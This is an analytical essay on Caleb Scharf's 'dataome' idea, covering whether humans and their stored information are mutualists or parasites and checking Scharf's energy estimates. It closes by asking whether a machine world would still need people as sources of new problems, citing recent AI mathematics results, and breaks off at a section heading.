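# Caleb Scharf on whether humans serve the dataome: symbiosis, parasitism and AI

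## The dataome and what it means to say it has interests

The dataome is the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf's name for all the information that humans hold, use and pass on outside their genes. Scharf argues that this information behaves like a living thing, that it and humans depend on each other, and that what helps it spread does not always help people. He set out the idea in an essay, *The Selfish Dataome* (2018), and then in a book, *The Ascent of Information* (2021).

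Scharf earned a doctorate in cosmology before moving into astrobiology, the study of life in the universe. He directed astrobiology at Columbia University from 2005 to 2022, according to NASA's profile, *Caleb Scharf*, and is now senior scientist for astrobiology at the agency's Ames Research Center. The idea of the dataome came out of that work. He told Nautilus in *My 3 Greatest Revelations* that, while preparing a talk on the search for intelligent life elsewhere, he asked himself what intelligent life is on Earth, and first thought of the information people generate. Astronomers who look for "technosignatures", signs of technology on distant worlds, tend to assume that advanced life will build things. In *The Origin of Technosignatures*, for Scientific American, Scharf asked why technology arises at all and answered that it follows from a dataome, much as the oxygen that living things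 add to a planet's air follows from their genomes.

### What the word covers

Scharf defines the dataome in the book as "all of the non-genetic data we carry externally and internally". He distinguishes data, the raw material, from information, which is data arranged in a way that gives it meaning. Some of the dataome stays in one person's brain and is lost when that person dies. Some passes from brain to brain without being written down. The rest is stored in letters, films, hard drives and chips, and lasts whether or not anybody looks at it. He also includes the design of the objects themselves. The layout of a book is information regardless of the words on its pages, and so is the plan of a library.

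His other definitions vary in scope. The 2018 essay covers only data "outside of our biological selves", and the Nautilus piece defines the dataome as externalized information in symbolic form, such as drawings, music and books. In an interview with Columbia's news service (Glasberg 2021, *The Information We Create Has a Life of Its Own*), he includes "temporary neural impulses" as well as libraries and machines. His summary for the Next Big Idea Club, also called *The Ascent of Information*, extends the term to pencils and bricks.

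The choice of definition matters because an argument about evolution cannot apply to a memory that dies with its owner and leaves no descendants. And if the dataome includes passing impulses in human brains, it becomes hard to say where the human stops and the dataome starts, but Scharf needs the two to be separate for their interests to differ. His case is strongest for material that people record and copy, which is much less than the broad definition covers.

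### From selfish genes to selfish data

The model is Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976). A gene that affects bodies in a way that gets more copies of it into the next generation becomes more common, and a gene with the opposite effect dies out. After enough generations, bodies look as if someone had designed them to pass on genes. The psychologist Susan Blackmore gives the standard vocabulary in *Temes* (2010), where the gene is a replicator, which copying preserves, and the animal or plant is a vehicle, which lives and dies without leaving a copy of itself. What helps the replicator spread can harm the vehicle. For example, a gene that makes a male fight harder for mates may spread even though it shortens his life.

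Scharf asks whether data stands to people as genes stand to bodies. Perhaps humans manufacture and protect their dataome purely for their own benefit. Or perhaps, he wrote in 2018, they do it "because the data makes us do this", since that is what carries the data into the future. The reasoning comes apart into four steps:

1. People inherit the dataome. Scharf's op-ed for the Los Angeles Times, *We are our data, our data are us* (2021), calls it "heritable and evolvable", and he points out that he can read a copy of a text from a thousand years ago.
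2. It varies. Stories move from page to film and records from archive to database, and they change on the way.
3. Some of it leaves more copies than the rest.
4. So over time the dataome fills up with whatever is good at leaving copies. Being useful to people is one way to be good at that, and there may be others.

These ideas are not unique to Scharf. In *Memes and Tremes* (2018), Blackmore uses the term universal Darwinism for the general principle that evolution must begin wherever there is copying with variation and selection. Punch cards are a decent example. Scharf discussed them with Michael Garfield on a Santa Fe Institute podcast, *Caleb Scharf on The Ascent of Information*, and estimated that American manufacturers made some 200 billion a year in the mid-1960s. Electronic storage, which was more flexible and more efficient, then replaced them. This was a form of selection, although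 engineers and their customers did the selecting.

### An interest without a wish

"Interest" here is meant in the evolutionary sense of whatever helps a thing leave copies or persist under natural selection. A sneezing host is in a cold virus's interest, even though the virus can't think. Scharf makes the same point when he says that the dataome "doesn't care if the data is cat videos or pictures of your sandwich". He says that growth is "fantastic" from the dataome's Darwinian point of view, whatever that growth does to the environment people live in.

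Scharf told Glasberg that the dataome "seems to have its own evolutionary imperatives" and that he proposes to see it as "an alternate living system". Much of the stronger language comes from others. The phrase "using you to get what it wants" and the statement that the dataome has "goals and needs" are both from Penguin Random House's description of his book *The Ascent of Information*. Columbia's introduction to its interview repeats "goals and needs" almost unchanged, and "emergent agency" is from Garfield's episode notes.

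Scharf is not always so careful. He writes in the op-ed of the "needs" of each side, and he suggested to Garfield that online fakery might be the dataome "figuring out another way to expand itself". As shorthand, this wording does no more harm than calling genes "selfish". For it to be literally true, something in the dataome would have to represent a goal and act on it, and the four steps above include nothing that does.

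### One organism, many replicators, or an effect of genes

It is still unclear what exactly has the interest. In the op-ed, Scharf writes as if the dataome were a single organism that people might have to nurse back to health. But natural selection acts on variants that do better or worse than one another, and Earth has only one human dataome, with no offspring. Scharf allows that other species have more limited dataomes, but these hardly compete with ours for the same minds and machines. A single thing can grow, but if it never had rivals, it cannot have become good at growing by outcompeting them.

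The four steps fit a population of items much better, such as songs, recipes, rumours and file formats competing for attention and storage. But then the interests belong to the individual items. A cat video "benefits" when people watch it instead of another video, regardless of the size or health of the whole dataome. The dataome may still grow as a by-product, much as a forest gets taller because each tree competes for light.

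Scharf moves between these two views without settling on one. In 2018 he worried that a flood of low-value data might mean that "data can get cancer". That makes sense if the dataome is a body and cat pictures are cells multiplying at its expense. By 2021 he treated all growth as good for the dataome, whatever its content, which would mean it can't get cancer.

A third possibility is that the dataome has no interests of its own because it is only an effect of human genes. Dawkins called the effects of genes beyond the body the extended phenotype. A beaver's dam is the usual example. Scharf describes another, a parasitic worm that makes infected ants look like ripe berries, so that birds eat them and scatter the worm's eggs. A commenter on *Technosignatures* (2021), a post on the space-science blog Centauri Dreams, argued that the dataome is simply a subset of the extended phenotype.

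Scharf replied to Garfield that the dataome is more than an extended phenotype because it is dynamic, and that termite nests don't grow exponentially as it does. That seems a weak reason, since a dam that grew very fast would still be an extended phenotype. His book gives a better reason, which is that Shakespeare had no heritable genes for his plays. The commenter is right that genes build the capacity to speak and write, but what people write has its own line of descent. Two neighbouring towns can fill their libraries with different books even though their readers do not differ genetically, because the books descend from other books.

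### Reproduction that runs through people

Books need people to print them, and Scharf grants that the dataome's reproduction and natural selection are "routed through our species". He says this should not be surprising, because the same thing happens when people selectively breed plants and animals or when ants farm fungus.

This is a good reply to the worry that dependence on people rules out evolution, since wheat evolves even though farmers choose the seed. The Evolving Thoughts blog post *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* adds that no reproducer is self-sufficient, because each needs an ecology, and even mammals would have no young in a vacuum. The reply gives less support to the claim that the dataome is alive. In a Goodreads review of *The Ascent of Information*, B. Rule objected that the dataome does not sustain itself in the way life does. Wheat is a poor comparison here because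 a grain in the soil, unlike a paperback, builds the next plant with its own machinery. A virus is a closer comparison because it borrows the machinery of a cell, but biologists have never agreed on whether viruses are alive.

The breeding comparison also raises a problem for Scharf. Breeders pick which traits spread, so if data is like wheat, one would expect it to evolve to suit people. But what people pick and what is good for them can differ. Growers have bred tobacco for centuries and carried it around the world, and it kills smokers. Scharf can argue that people likewise spread data that isn't good for them. This is a smaller claim than that the dataome has an agenda, and much easier to believe.

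Whether the dataome is alive matters less than the reviews suggest. Scharf argues that life began when self-propagating, evolving information took hold in organic molecules, and that a dataome is the same sort of thing in a different material. The op-ed says it has "all the hallmarks of a living system". But Scharf's summary of the book opens by admitting that scientists struggle to say what a living thing is, and in *Astrobiology in the Time of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) he writes that no theory of how life arises and operates has yet won consensus. Without an agreed list of hallmarks, it is hard to check that something has them all. Scharf is more guarded in a line from *The Ascent of Information* quoted by Kirkus Reviews, where he writes that nobody really knows whether the existing paradigms of biology "can, or should, describe all of this".

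Rule also could not see what the metaphor of life contributes, and the Centauri Dreams post raises a similar doubt about what the framing adds to the tools that searchers for technosignatures already have. Scharf could drop the word "life" and keep his argument about interests, because a single gene has evolutionary interests even though it is not alive on most accounts.

### Memes and machine-made replicators

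In 1976, Dawkins ended *The Selfish Gene* by proposing a second replicator, after the gene. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *What defines a meme*, he said it had emerged in the "soup" of human culture and named it the meme, a tune, phrase or skill that spreads by imitation. Scharf accepts memes as part of the dataome but thinks the dataome includes more, because a carved inscription or a hard drive persists even if nobody remembers its contents.

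The standard objection to memes is that culture does not come in separate units, and that people rebuild ideas from what they understood, with changes, rather than copying them. This matters because selection can accumulate improvements only if they survive the next round of copying. Blackmore lists these complaints and answers that some memes are discrete and some do form lineages; Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who study cultural evolution, deny that cultural variants are replicators at all. Evolving Thoughts takes a middle position, that culture evolves as long as parent items cause their offspring to share their traits, even without exact, digital-style copying. On any of these views, Scharf's stored data largely avoids the objection, since a copied file can match the original bit for bit. The remembered and spoken parts of the dataome are as open to the objection as memes are.

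Blackmore later proposed a third replicator: digital information that machines store, copy, vary and select. She called its units "temes" and later "tremes". According to the Royal Society of Victoria's *Memes and Tremes*, this information counts as a distinct replicator only if machines copy, vary and select it independently of humans. In 2010 Blackmore conceded the obvious objection that people still did most of the selecting. Her concession is now dated. Search engines were already selecting information in 2010, and generative AI, whose explosive growth Scharf dates to the 2020s, now does a lot of the varying. People still build these systems, though, and decide much of what they are for.

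Scharf's dataome includes clay tablets, which people have to copy, so his claim doesn't require the dataome to reproduce without human help. His claim is therefore easier to defend than Blackmore's, but also less startling.

### Firms and users as the interested parties

A simpler explanation for the growth of data is that people want it to grow. Another commenter at Centauri Dreams put the obsession with data down to "financial greed". The Yale Law Journal article *A relational theory of data governance* describes "datafication", the conversion of information about people into a commodity, and how central collecting this information is to technology firms. On this view, a company stores clicks because they bring in money and a user posts pictures because friends reply, so the explanation doesn't require a dataome with interests of its own.

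Scharf partly concedes the point. He told Garfield that the algorithms that keep people scrolling exist because "other people are trying to make a living", and described the result as a closed loop in which the burden keeps rising.

The two explanations can both be true. Wheat covers a plain because it is profitable, but it also had to be a kind that farmers would choose. Both explanations predict that useful, entertaining and profitable data will spread, which is most of what people observe. Data that keeps multiplying without benefiting either the people who store it or the people who use it would help tell them apart. Cases where everyone would like to stop but nobody dares to are poor evidence, because ordinary competition between firms also produces them. Total bytes and electricity use don't settle the question either, because somebody agreed to pay each bill.

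## Whether the relationship is mutual or parasitic

Even if data has evolutionary interests of its own, people may benefit from carrying it. In everyday speech, "symbiosis" suggests that both sides benefit, but biologists use the word for any close, lasting association between different kinds of organism, whether it helps or harms them. They call it mutualism when both sides gain more than they lose, and parasitism when one side gains at the other's net expense. Head lice, for example, are parasites that live and feed on people and make them itch.

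A relationship can change from one kind to the other. The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks give an example in a 2025 article republished by ZME Science. The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, eats dead skin and parasites off larger fish, which benefits both. Sometimes a wrasse cheats and nips the fish it is cleaning. If it does this often enough, it becomes a parasite, although the two fish live just as closely as before.

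Scharf uses "symbiosis" in the biologists' sense. He wrote in his Los Angeles Times op-ed that the relationship between humans and the dataome, like all symbioses, is "often, but not always, mutually beneficial". In *The rule of information*, Scharf (2022) argues that the dataome moved memory, communication and problem-solving outside the body, which helped make humans one of the most successful species Earth has seen. The burdens he describes are the energy, raw materials and attention that data takes up, and the political instability that false information can cause. In 2018 he asked whether the symbiosis is "still healthy", and four years later he thought it "not obvious" that the benefits would continue to outweigh the burdens. Both remarks imply that people have benefited on balance so far.

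Scharf does not call the dataome a parasite. The word is absent from his 2018 essay, his 2021 articles, his long conversation with Garfield and the lines of the book that reviewers quote. In the closest of those lines, quoted in Publishers Weekly, he writes that the dataome has "insinuated itself into our most basic survival needs", which could describe either a parasite or helpful gut bacteria. Only the publisher's slogan goes further. Calling the dataome a parasite is therefore an inference from Scharf's argument.

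### Microbes, organelles and tumours

Scharf's favourite comparison is with the microbiome, the tens of trillions of single-celled organisms that live in and on a human body. In his 2018 essay, he compares humans to the microbes. Gut bacteria have to work to support the body they live in, so it is a burden to them as well as an advantage, and Scharf says the same of the dataome and humans. In his 2021 summary for the Next Big Idea Club, he instead compares the dataome to the microbes. He suggests that a microbiome may push its host towards habits that are a bit unhealthy in the long term, and that people compromise because they can't survive without it.

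Both versions describe a mutualism with some friction, but people have much more control as the host, who can change diet or take antibiotics, than as a gut bacterium, which can do little about the person it lives in.

The 2018 essay also suggests that humans may now be a "supporting organelle" for their own dataome. An organelle is a working part of a cell, so on this picture people serve the data. But the liver serves the body too, and nobody calls the body a parasite on the liver, because the two live and die together. Scharf told Garfield that the relationship might be endosymbiotic, meaning that one partner lives inside the other. The same reasoning applies there, because a dataome that killed off its humans would come to a halt. This protects only people's survival, however, since a dataome could carry on just as well if it kept them alive and miserable.

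His third comparison, of low-value data to a cancer, differs from the others because a tumour grows from the body's own cells and so is not a symbiont. By this analogy, the cat pictures harm the dataome as well as people, and clearing them out would benefit both.

That depends on being able to tell which data is worthless. Scharf gave Garfield a good reason to doubt that we can. An ancient merchant's notes on sales of corn and chili peppers had no apparent interest to posterity, but archaeologists now use them to learn about lost trade routes. Cat pictures, unlike tumours, might also prove useful after a few thousand years, and people already enjoy them.

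### What Shakespeare costs

The 2018 essay opens by estimating the burden that Shakespeare's works place on readers. His 37 plays contain 835,997 words, and printers have produced an estimated 2 to 4 billion copies of his plays and other writings. Picking up a book or putting it back takes a few joules (one joule lifts an apple about a metre). Scharf estimates that over four centuries readers have spent well over 4 trillion joules just lifting and lowering these books.

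Dividing 4 trillion joules by the number of copies gives 1,000 to 2,000 joules each. If moving a copy once takes 4 or 5 joules, people would have to move each one 200 to 500 times on average. That is a lot for a school edition that mostly sits in a cupboard, but it isn't absurd for an estimate of this kind.

The total is small when spread over 400 years: 4 trillion joules averages about 300 watts, roughly what three human bodies run on. Lifting a book also takes far less energy than making it. Scharf reports that American mills used about 2,400 trillion BTU in 2006 to make 99.5 million tons of pulp and paper. The essay converts this to "4 million trillion trillion trillion Joules", more energy than the Sun puts out in 300 million years. The correct conversion is about 2.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> joules. The error doesn't affect his figure of 28,000 joules per gram of paper, which matches the correct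 total divided by 99.5 million American tons. At that rate, a 200-gram paperback takes 5.6 million joules to make, several thousand times the energy its readers use to lift it.

Another of his figures about paper is less convincing. In the op-ed he wrote that punch cards at their peak may have taken as much as 10% of the energy the United States got from burning coal. A card weighed about 2.5 grams. At 28,000 joules a gram, a year's output of 200 billion cards would have needed the energy in about half a million tonnes of coal, or about 0.1% of the roughly 400 million tonnes the country burned each year. Running the machines would add to this, but to reach 10% they would have had to use about a hundred times as much energy as the paper did.

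None of these sums includes what people got in return, for which there is no figure in joules. Scharf told Garfield that an exhausting family day in Stratford-upon-Avon, Shakespeare's birthplace, left him wondering why people spend so much time and money on a dead man's words. But he also says in the essay that we can forgive Shakespeare because he "wrote some good stuff".

### The electricity forecasts

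Scharf worries most about the electronic part of the burden. In 2021 he gave several dates for when it would become overwhelming. In his Next Big Idea Club summary, he wrote that computing and storage could exceed "today's global electricity budget" in as little as 14 years, or by 2035. In the op-ed he said within 20 years, again for electricity. In Nautilus he said 20 to 40 years, but there he compared the dataome with all the energy that civilization generates, which is a much bigger claim because electricity makes up only about a fifth of the energy people use. In his 2022 commentary he also referred to energy in general and gave a date of 2040, taking the projection from a 2015 report by semiconductor industry bodies.

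Only one of these pieces gives enough detail to check. Scharf, in *We Are the Aliens*, starts from digital electronics using 3 to 4% of the world's electricity and needing about 40% more power every year. At that pace they would match the whole of the current supply in about ten years. He says 20 because he allows for better efficiency and better power generation, which amounts to assuming growth of about 18% a year. (He also puts average world electricity production at six to seven terawatts, about twice the true figure, but the forecast depends on the share and not on the total.)

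The newest figures for data centres are in the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026. It reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. That was about 1.7% of world consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts at 28,600 terawatt-hours. The agency expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of the total.

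Growth of 17% is close to what Scharf's 20-year forecast needed. But data centres started from a small base, and the IEA's projection for 2030 implies that growth will slow to about 14% a year. To match the world's present electricity use by 2035, they would have to grow by about 50% a year. In the agency's high case, reported in PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030*, they account for about 4.4% of world demand that year. Phones, home computers and networks use power as well, but they would need to draw more than ten times as much as the data centres for the 14-year forecast to hold. The later dates are harder to rule out, because no one knows how long the growth will last.

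Scharf was more accurate about the present and about the mechanism. He told Garfield that the digital world already takes as much energy and resources as the metabolism of around 700 million people. At 100 watts a person, that is about 610 terawatt-hours a year, the same order of magnitude as the IEA's figure. He also argues that growth in data keeps outrunning gains in efficiency. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but total use keeps climbing. This is partly because newer uses such as video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text.

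Data can save energy too. The IEA estimates that established uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, if companies and governments remove the barriers to adopting them. Data centres are projected to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 3.4 exajoules. The savings may never arrive in full, and a joule of electricity is not equivalent to a joule of fuel, but data centres can use a lot of electricity and still bring a net gain.

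### Whose loss, and compared with what

To show that the dataome is a parasite, Scharf would need to show that people are worse off overall with it than without it. Showing that it takes something from them is not enough, since gut bacteria eat some of their host's food and are still worth having.

Biologists can often test whether a relationship between organisms is mutual or parasitic by removing the partner and watching what happens to the host. Nobody can do that with humans and the dataome. Scharf holds that humans "must have the dataome to function as a species", and that the two appeared together some 200,000 years ago. If he is right, there has never been a human population without a dataome to compare with, and taking it away would be a disaster. The dataome would therefore almost certainly count as good for us when compared with having no data at all.

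Our dependence on data doesn't show that we benefit from it. Brown and Brooks point out that banks and governments have moved their services onto apps. Someone who gives up their phone now may lose access to their bank account, but only because other people redesigned these services around phones. Some of our dependence on data may have arisen the same way.

A fairer comparison is with a dataome that is somewhat smaller or differently made up. Scharf suggested something like this in 2018, when he asked whether there is an optimal balance between the advantages and the burden. He suspected that the burden was the highest it had ever been, and said the benefit hadn't necessarily kept pace. On this view, the benefits of writing, medicine and science could far outweigh their burden, making the relationship mutualistic overall, even if the latest billion gigabytes are a net burden.

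The answer also depends on whose losses are counted. Biologists usually measure benefit by survival and offspring, and by that measure the human species has done extremely well out of its dataome. But population size is a poor guide to how individuals fare. Chickens outnumber every other bird because of their relationship with us, but a chicken in a battery cage lives badly. The gains and losses also fall on different people. Scharf reminded Garfield that a substantial fraction of humanity is functionally illiterate, yet everyone feels the dataome's effects. A farmer who can't read and whose crops fail in a hotter climate could lose overall from data that makes a programmer rich.

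Scharf says that the dataome's growth can harm the ecosystems that humans rely on. This is a serious charge, but it applies equally to wheat farming and cities. Harm to other species is relevant to whether the dataome is a parasite on humans only to the extent that it also hurts humans. Someone who thinks the biosphere matters for its own sake will want to count that harm anyway, and should then ask whether humans and their data together are the parasite.

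### The case against smartphones

Brown and Brooks call smartphones parasitic, a charge Scharf avoids making against the dataome as a whole. Their 2025 paper in the Australasian Journal of Philosophy, *Smartphones: Parts of Our Minds? Or Parasites?*, addresses the philosophical debate over whether a phone can be part of its owner's mind, as a notebook perhaps can. In a passage quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, they describe phones as "symbiotic partners" whose activity partly reflects the goals of the companies behind them.

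In their article for general readers, they argue that people's relationship with their phones began as a mutualism, because phones helped them stay in touch and find their way. It turned parasitic, they say, when popular apps began to serve their makers and advertisers more than their users, who lose sleep and suffer weaker offline relationships and mood disorders. They limit the claim to "at least some of the time".

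Their definition of a parasite is too loose for this purpose. It requires only that the host be harmed, and the article lists harms and benefits without weighing them against each other. A phone that ruins its owner's sleep but helps them manage their diabetes may still do them more good than harm. But researchers could at least check their claim, because it is clear who gains, and the phone can be compared with the same phone running apps designed to be easy to stop using. It is hard to say what would count as a gain for the dataome.

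If the winners are the companies' shareholders and advertisers, however, then some humans are exploiting others through the phone, which is parasitism only by analogy. Scharf's way of thinking is still useful here, because features that hold attention, such as endless scrolling, have spread from one app to another and have a line of descent whichever company profits from them. He comes close to Brown and Brooks's view when he writes that social media gives people connection and opportunity while draining their attention and resources.

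Brown and Brooks also explain how one partner in a mutualism can deter the other from exploiting it. A large fish that a wrasse has bitten may chase it away or stop visiting. This works because the fish notices the bite and can go elsewhere. Phone users often can't see how an app is exploiting them and can't easily leave, so Brown and Brooks doubt that individual choice will be enough and favour collective limits, such as Australia's ban on social media for children. The charge of parasitism is easiest to test for particular apps, feeds and file formats, because people can withdraw from these but not from the dataome as a whole.

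## Whether a machine world would still need people

People can't give up the dataome, and Scharf thinks it would still depend on them even if machines came to do most of its work. He makes this argument in two paragraphs at the end of his summary for the Next Big Idea Club, but leaves out several steps.

### Engines of invention

Scharf says the dataome has grown exponentially for as long as there have been humans, and that humans are locked into a symbiosis with it. Machines can solve problems, but he says nobody has built one capable of open-endedness, the capacity to keep producing new things and new problems without a fixed end point. Such a machine would have to "think of the next problem to solve", as living things do all the time. He therefore expects the machine world to preserve humans as "the engines of invention and novelty", much as complex cells have preserved their mitochondria,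 the energy-producing parts that descend from free-living bacteria. He adds that nobody has to decide on this, because natural selection will bring it about as the best solution to survival.

One missing step is why a machine world would need novelty. Many living things get by with very little of it, and some cyanobacteria look much like their fossils from more than a billion years ago. The best reason comes from AI research. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis on training AI systems, argues that they hit a "learning wall" when the supply of challenges is finite. This claim is about learning, not survival, but a machine world that had stopped learning might not cope when its ores ran out or a new kind of computer virus appeared.

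The argument also needs competing dataomes for selection to act on. Selection preserved mitochondria because there were vast numbers of cells, and those whose mitochondria failed left fewer descendants. The human dataome has no such rivals, so if it got rid of people and then stagnated, no dataome that had kept its people would replace it.

Selection could still work among companies or countries if those that kept people in their laboratories did better than those that automated everything. But selection acts on current success, so it would also favour a company that prospered for ten years by dropping people whose ideas it would need in fifty years.

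### A singularity in the past

Futurists call the point at which machines improve so fast that they surpass people the technological singularity. Scharf told Nautilus that the real singularity happened about 200,000 years ago, when humans began to carry information through time outside their bodies. He called the predicted future singularity "a nice fantasy" and part of a continuum. In his summary of the book, he says people are still inside the original event, because an exponential curve can look like a sudden transition.

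Scharf dates the first dataome to the appearance of *Homo sapiens* and says it consisted of language, tools and cave paintings. That date is doubtful, because these seem to have appeared in steps rather than all at once. Stone tools are more than three million years old, the oldest known cave paintings are well under 100,000 years old, and nobody knows when language began.

The idea of a past singularity is still a useful correction to stories in which machines appear from nowhere and confront people who had managed without them. Any future machine will descend from a very long partnership, but a long partnership can end. If growth really is a continuum, machines might reach a stage further along it where they can do without people. The origin of life about four billion years ago was a bigger transition than any since, and the dinosaurs still went extinct. A past singularity therefore doesn't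 protect people by itself, and Scharf's prediction depends on the argument about novelty.

### Machines that turn back into animals

Five years earlier, Scharf had suggested for a different reason that biology might have a long future. His essay *Where do minds belong?* (Scharf, 2016), written for the magazine Aeon, begins with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no aliens although life elsewhere seems possible. One proposed answer is that advanced aliens have all become machines, so unlike familiar life that we wouldn't recognise them. Scharf suggested that intelligence might instead move back and forth between living bodies and machines.

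A human brain runs on about 20 watts. According to a blogger's summary, *Where Will Our Intelligence Take Us, or Take Us Over?* (2016), Scharf argued that even future computers can be expected to be less energy-efficient than what evolution has produced. A machine intelligence that had replaced its makers and spread across its galaxy might therefore have to return to biology, perhaps in a more refined form. It would then need habitable surroundings again, and might no longer want to expand.

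This only partly supports the 2021 conclusion. In both arguments, biology has something machines lack. But a machine that builds itself a better brain out of living cells would not need to keep existing humans, and might compete with them for food. The energy argument has also weakened, because a given AI task now needs far less energy than before.

Scharf (2020) suggested a third reason in *Is Biology Best?*, where he wondered why no self-replicating alien machines seem to have reached the solar system. He speculated that perhaps only "endlessly adaptable carbon molecules" can copy and repair themselves robustly, but noted that we may not have looked hard enough for the machines.

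Scharf's confidence in biology has changed less than his reasons for it. These reasons might all be right, but none is specific to humans. He says that biological life produces novelty all the time, which is true of evolution, but evolution also works through beetles and orchids. To show that a machine world would keep *people*, he needs the novelty that comes from thinking, where AI competes with them.

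### The source of the "last grand challenge"

Scharf supports the claim about open-endedness with the phrase "last grand challenge" of computing and robotics, without giving a source. It almost certainly comes from a 2017 article by the AI researchers Stanley, Lehman and Soros, *Open-endedness: The last grand challenge you've never heard of*. Shortening the phrase changes its meaning. The researchers were complaining that hardly anyone knew about the problem, whereas everyone has heard of grand challenges such as curing cancer. They did not say it would be the last thing machines learned to do, and they thought it looked "eminently achievable", perhaps soon.

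Stanley and colleagues take evolution on Earth as their model, comparing it to a single run of one program that has kept producing new things for billions of years. Programs that imitate evolution stop producing anything new within days. Stanley and Lehman had made some progress with a method called novelty search, which rewards a candidate for behaving differently from everything before it, regardless of how well it performs a task. Simulated two-legged robots learned to walk this way, and on average walked better than robots bred for walking. But there are only so many interesting ways to walk. Evolution in nature avoids this limit because its solutions create new opportunities, as when trees made giraffes possible. Stanley and colleagues conclude that the highest level of open-endedness requires "new problems to solve" as well as new solutions.

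Scharf uses the same standard but draws the opposite lesson from the human brain, whose creativity he thinks machines lack. Stanley and colleagues note that the brain is open-ended although it is not an evolutionary process, and they take this as a sign that open-endedness can arise in many materials, including artificial neural networks.

They also say that open-endedness comes in degrees, which helps make sense of more recent work. *Hyperagents* (2026) reports that researchers have already shown that AI systems can keep generating diverse and increasingly complex things, and sets out to build systems that improve how they generate them. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) argues that AI is still far from the stronger kind of open-endedness, which would expand the range of problems and concepts. Training a model to predict the next word does not directly reward it for inventing a basic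 concept, especially one whose value becomes clear only after people change how they think about the subject. Scharf's statement that no one has succeeded is therefore out of date for weaker forms of open-endedness but still holds for the strongest.

Researchers have also tried letting AI choose its own problems. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) tested a language-model agent that had to set its own goals. The agent kept repeating tasks, depended heavily on how the researchers worded its instructions, and failed to work out what was worth remembering. The researchers attributed these failures to its training, which had prepared it to solve one well-defined task at a time, and expected that different training could produce strong open-ended agents. The experiment is more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since.

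A later attempt went better. *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?* (2026) describes an agent that produced 665 problems in differential geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces. Many had research value and were new to the experts who checked them, but the paper calls them "not so exciting" and says that none resembles the Poincaré conjecture, a famous question about the shape of three-dimensional spaces. Nearly all working mathematicians also fall short of that standard. If a machine world can get ordinary good problems from a machine, it needs people only for the exceptional ones.

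### Who asked about the Riemann hypothesis

In the most famous recent case of AI doing mathematics, an AI model helped solve a problem that a person had posed 167 years earlier. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the places where it equals zero), which determine how the prime numbers are distributed. It says that all the zeros that matter for this lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof fills about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran four separate machine checks and found no errors.

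*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had the two of them combine two quite different ideas in a simplified "toy setting", then guided them to the matching situation in the real problem, where "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof descends from an older argument for a related problem, which relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a root repeats. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude suggested using √X links for a sum of length X. It is hard not to call this an invention, and Alpöge expected it to make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

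Commentators disagree about how much the human mattered. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have done it alone, and that an exceptional mathematician guided it for months. The mathematics blogger Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, doesn't know how much of Alpöge's success came from skill with AI and how much from better models and more computing power, but suspects some of both.

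An earlier attempt gives Marcus some support. In August, Anthropic described how Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked again, and Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, while Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going". It did not prove the hypothesis, but it showed that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from mathematicians' previous 41.6%. The comparison with November is imperfect because the model and the known techniques may both have changed in three months.

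The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), took the August result as evidence that AI can do interesting research as well as solve the problems people give it. Claude did reach a result that Sumner had not asked it to pursue. But the question it answered was an old one, and mathematicians had been raising that percentage for decades.

In November, too, the question came from people. Alpöge had secretly planned since student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis, according to a passage of the statement that Borretti (2026) quotes in *Re*. In July, when Alpöge announced that the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem almost 90 years old, was false, Alpöge thanked a friend "for asking about it" and the AI model for doing the work, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*. But nobody in these cases asked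 the machine to choose a question, so they can't show that it would have chosen badly. They do show that people are no longer the only source of new ideas for solving problems, which was half of the job Scharf reserved for them.

Machines might take longer to learn to pose problems than to solve them, because the value of a question is harder to test. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test". A checker can accept or reject a proof, but it may take a century to find out whether a question was worth asking, which is too slow to be a good training signal.

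For a while this could make people more valuable. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) gave AI models 200 conjectures, one from each of 200 randomly chosen mathematics papers. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 and proofs of 55. When a language model reviewed these answers, 84% held up, covering just over half of the 200 conjectures, although some of the counterexamples only exploited a condition that the conjecture's author had forgotten to state. If machines can settle half of what mathematicians conjecture, good questions become scarce relative to answers. But that scarcity also gives people a reason to build machines that ask good questions, and *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* already describes plans to train agents to pick their own tasks.

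In a lecture quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao proposes another role for people. He argues that mathematicians should care less about proving things first and more about "proof digestion", the work of explaining a result and finding its right proof. This is a good plan for people who want to understand mathematics, but it isn't a reason for a machine world to keep them. Machines are also already helping with this work. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page draft guide to the Riemann proof with Claude and two other AI systems.

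### What complex cells did to their mitochondria

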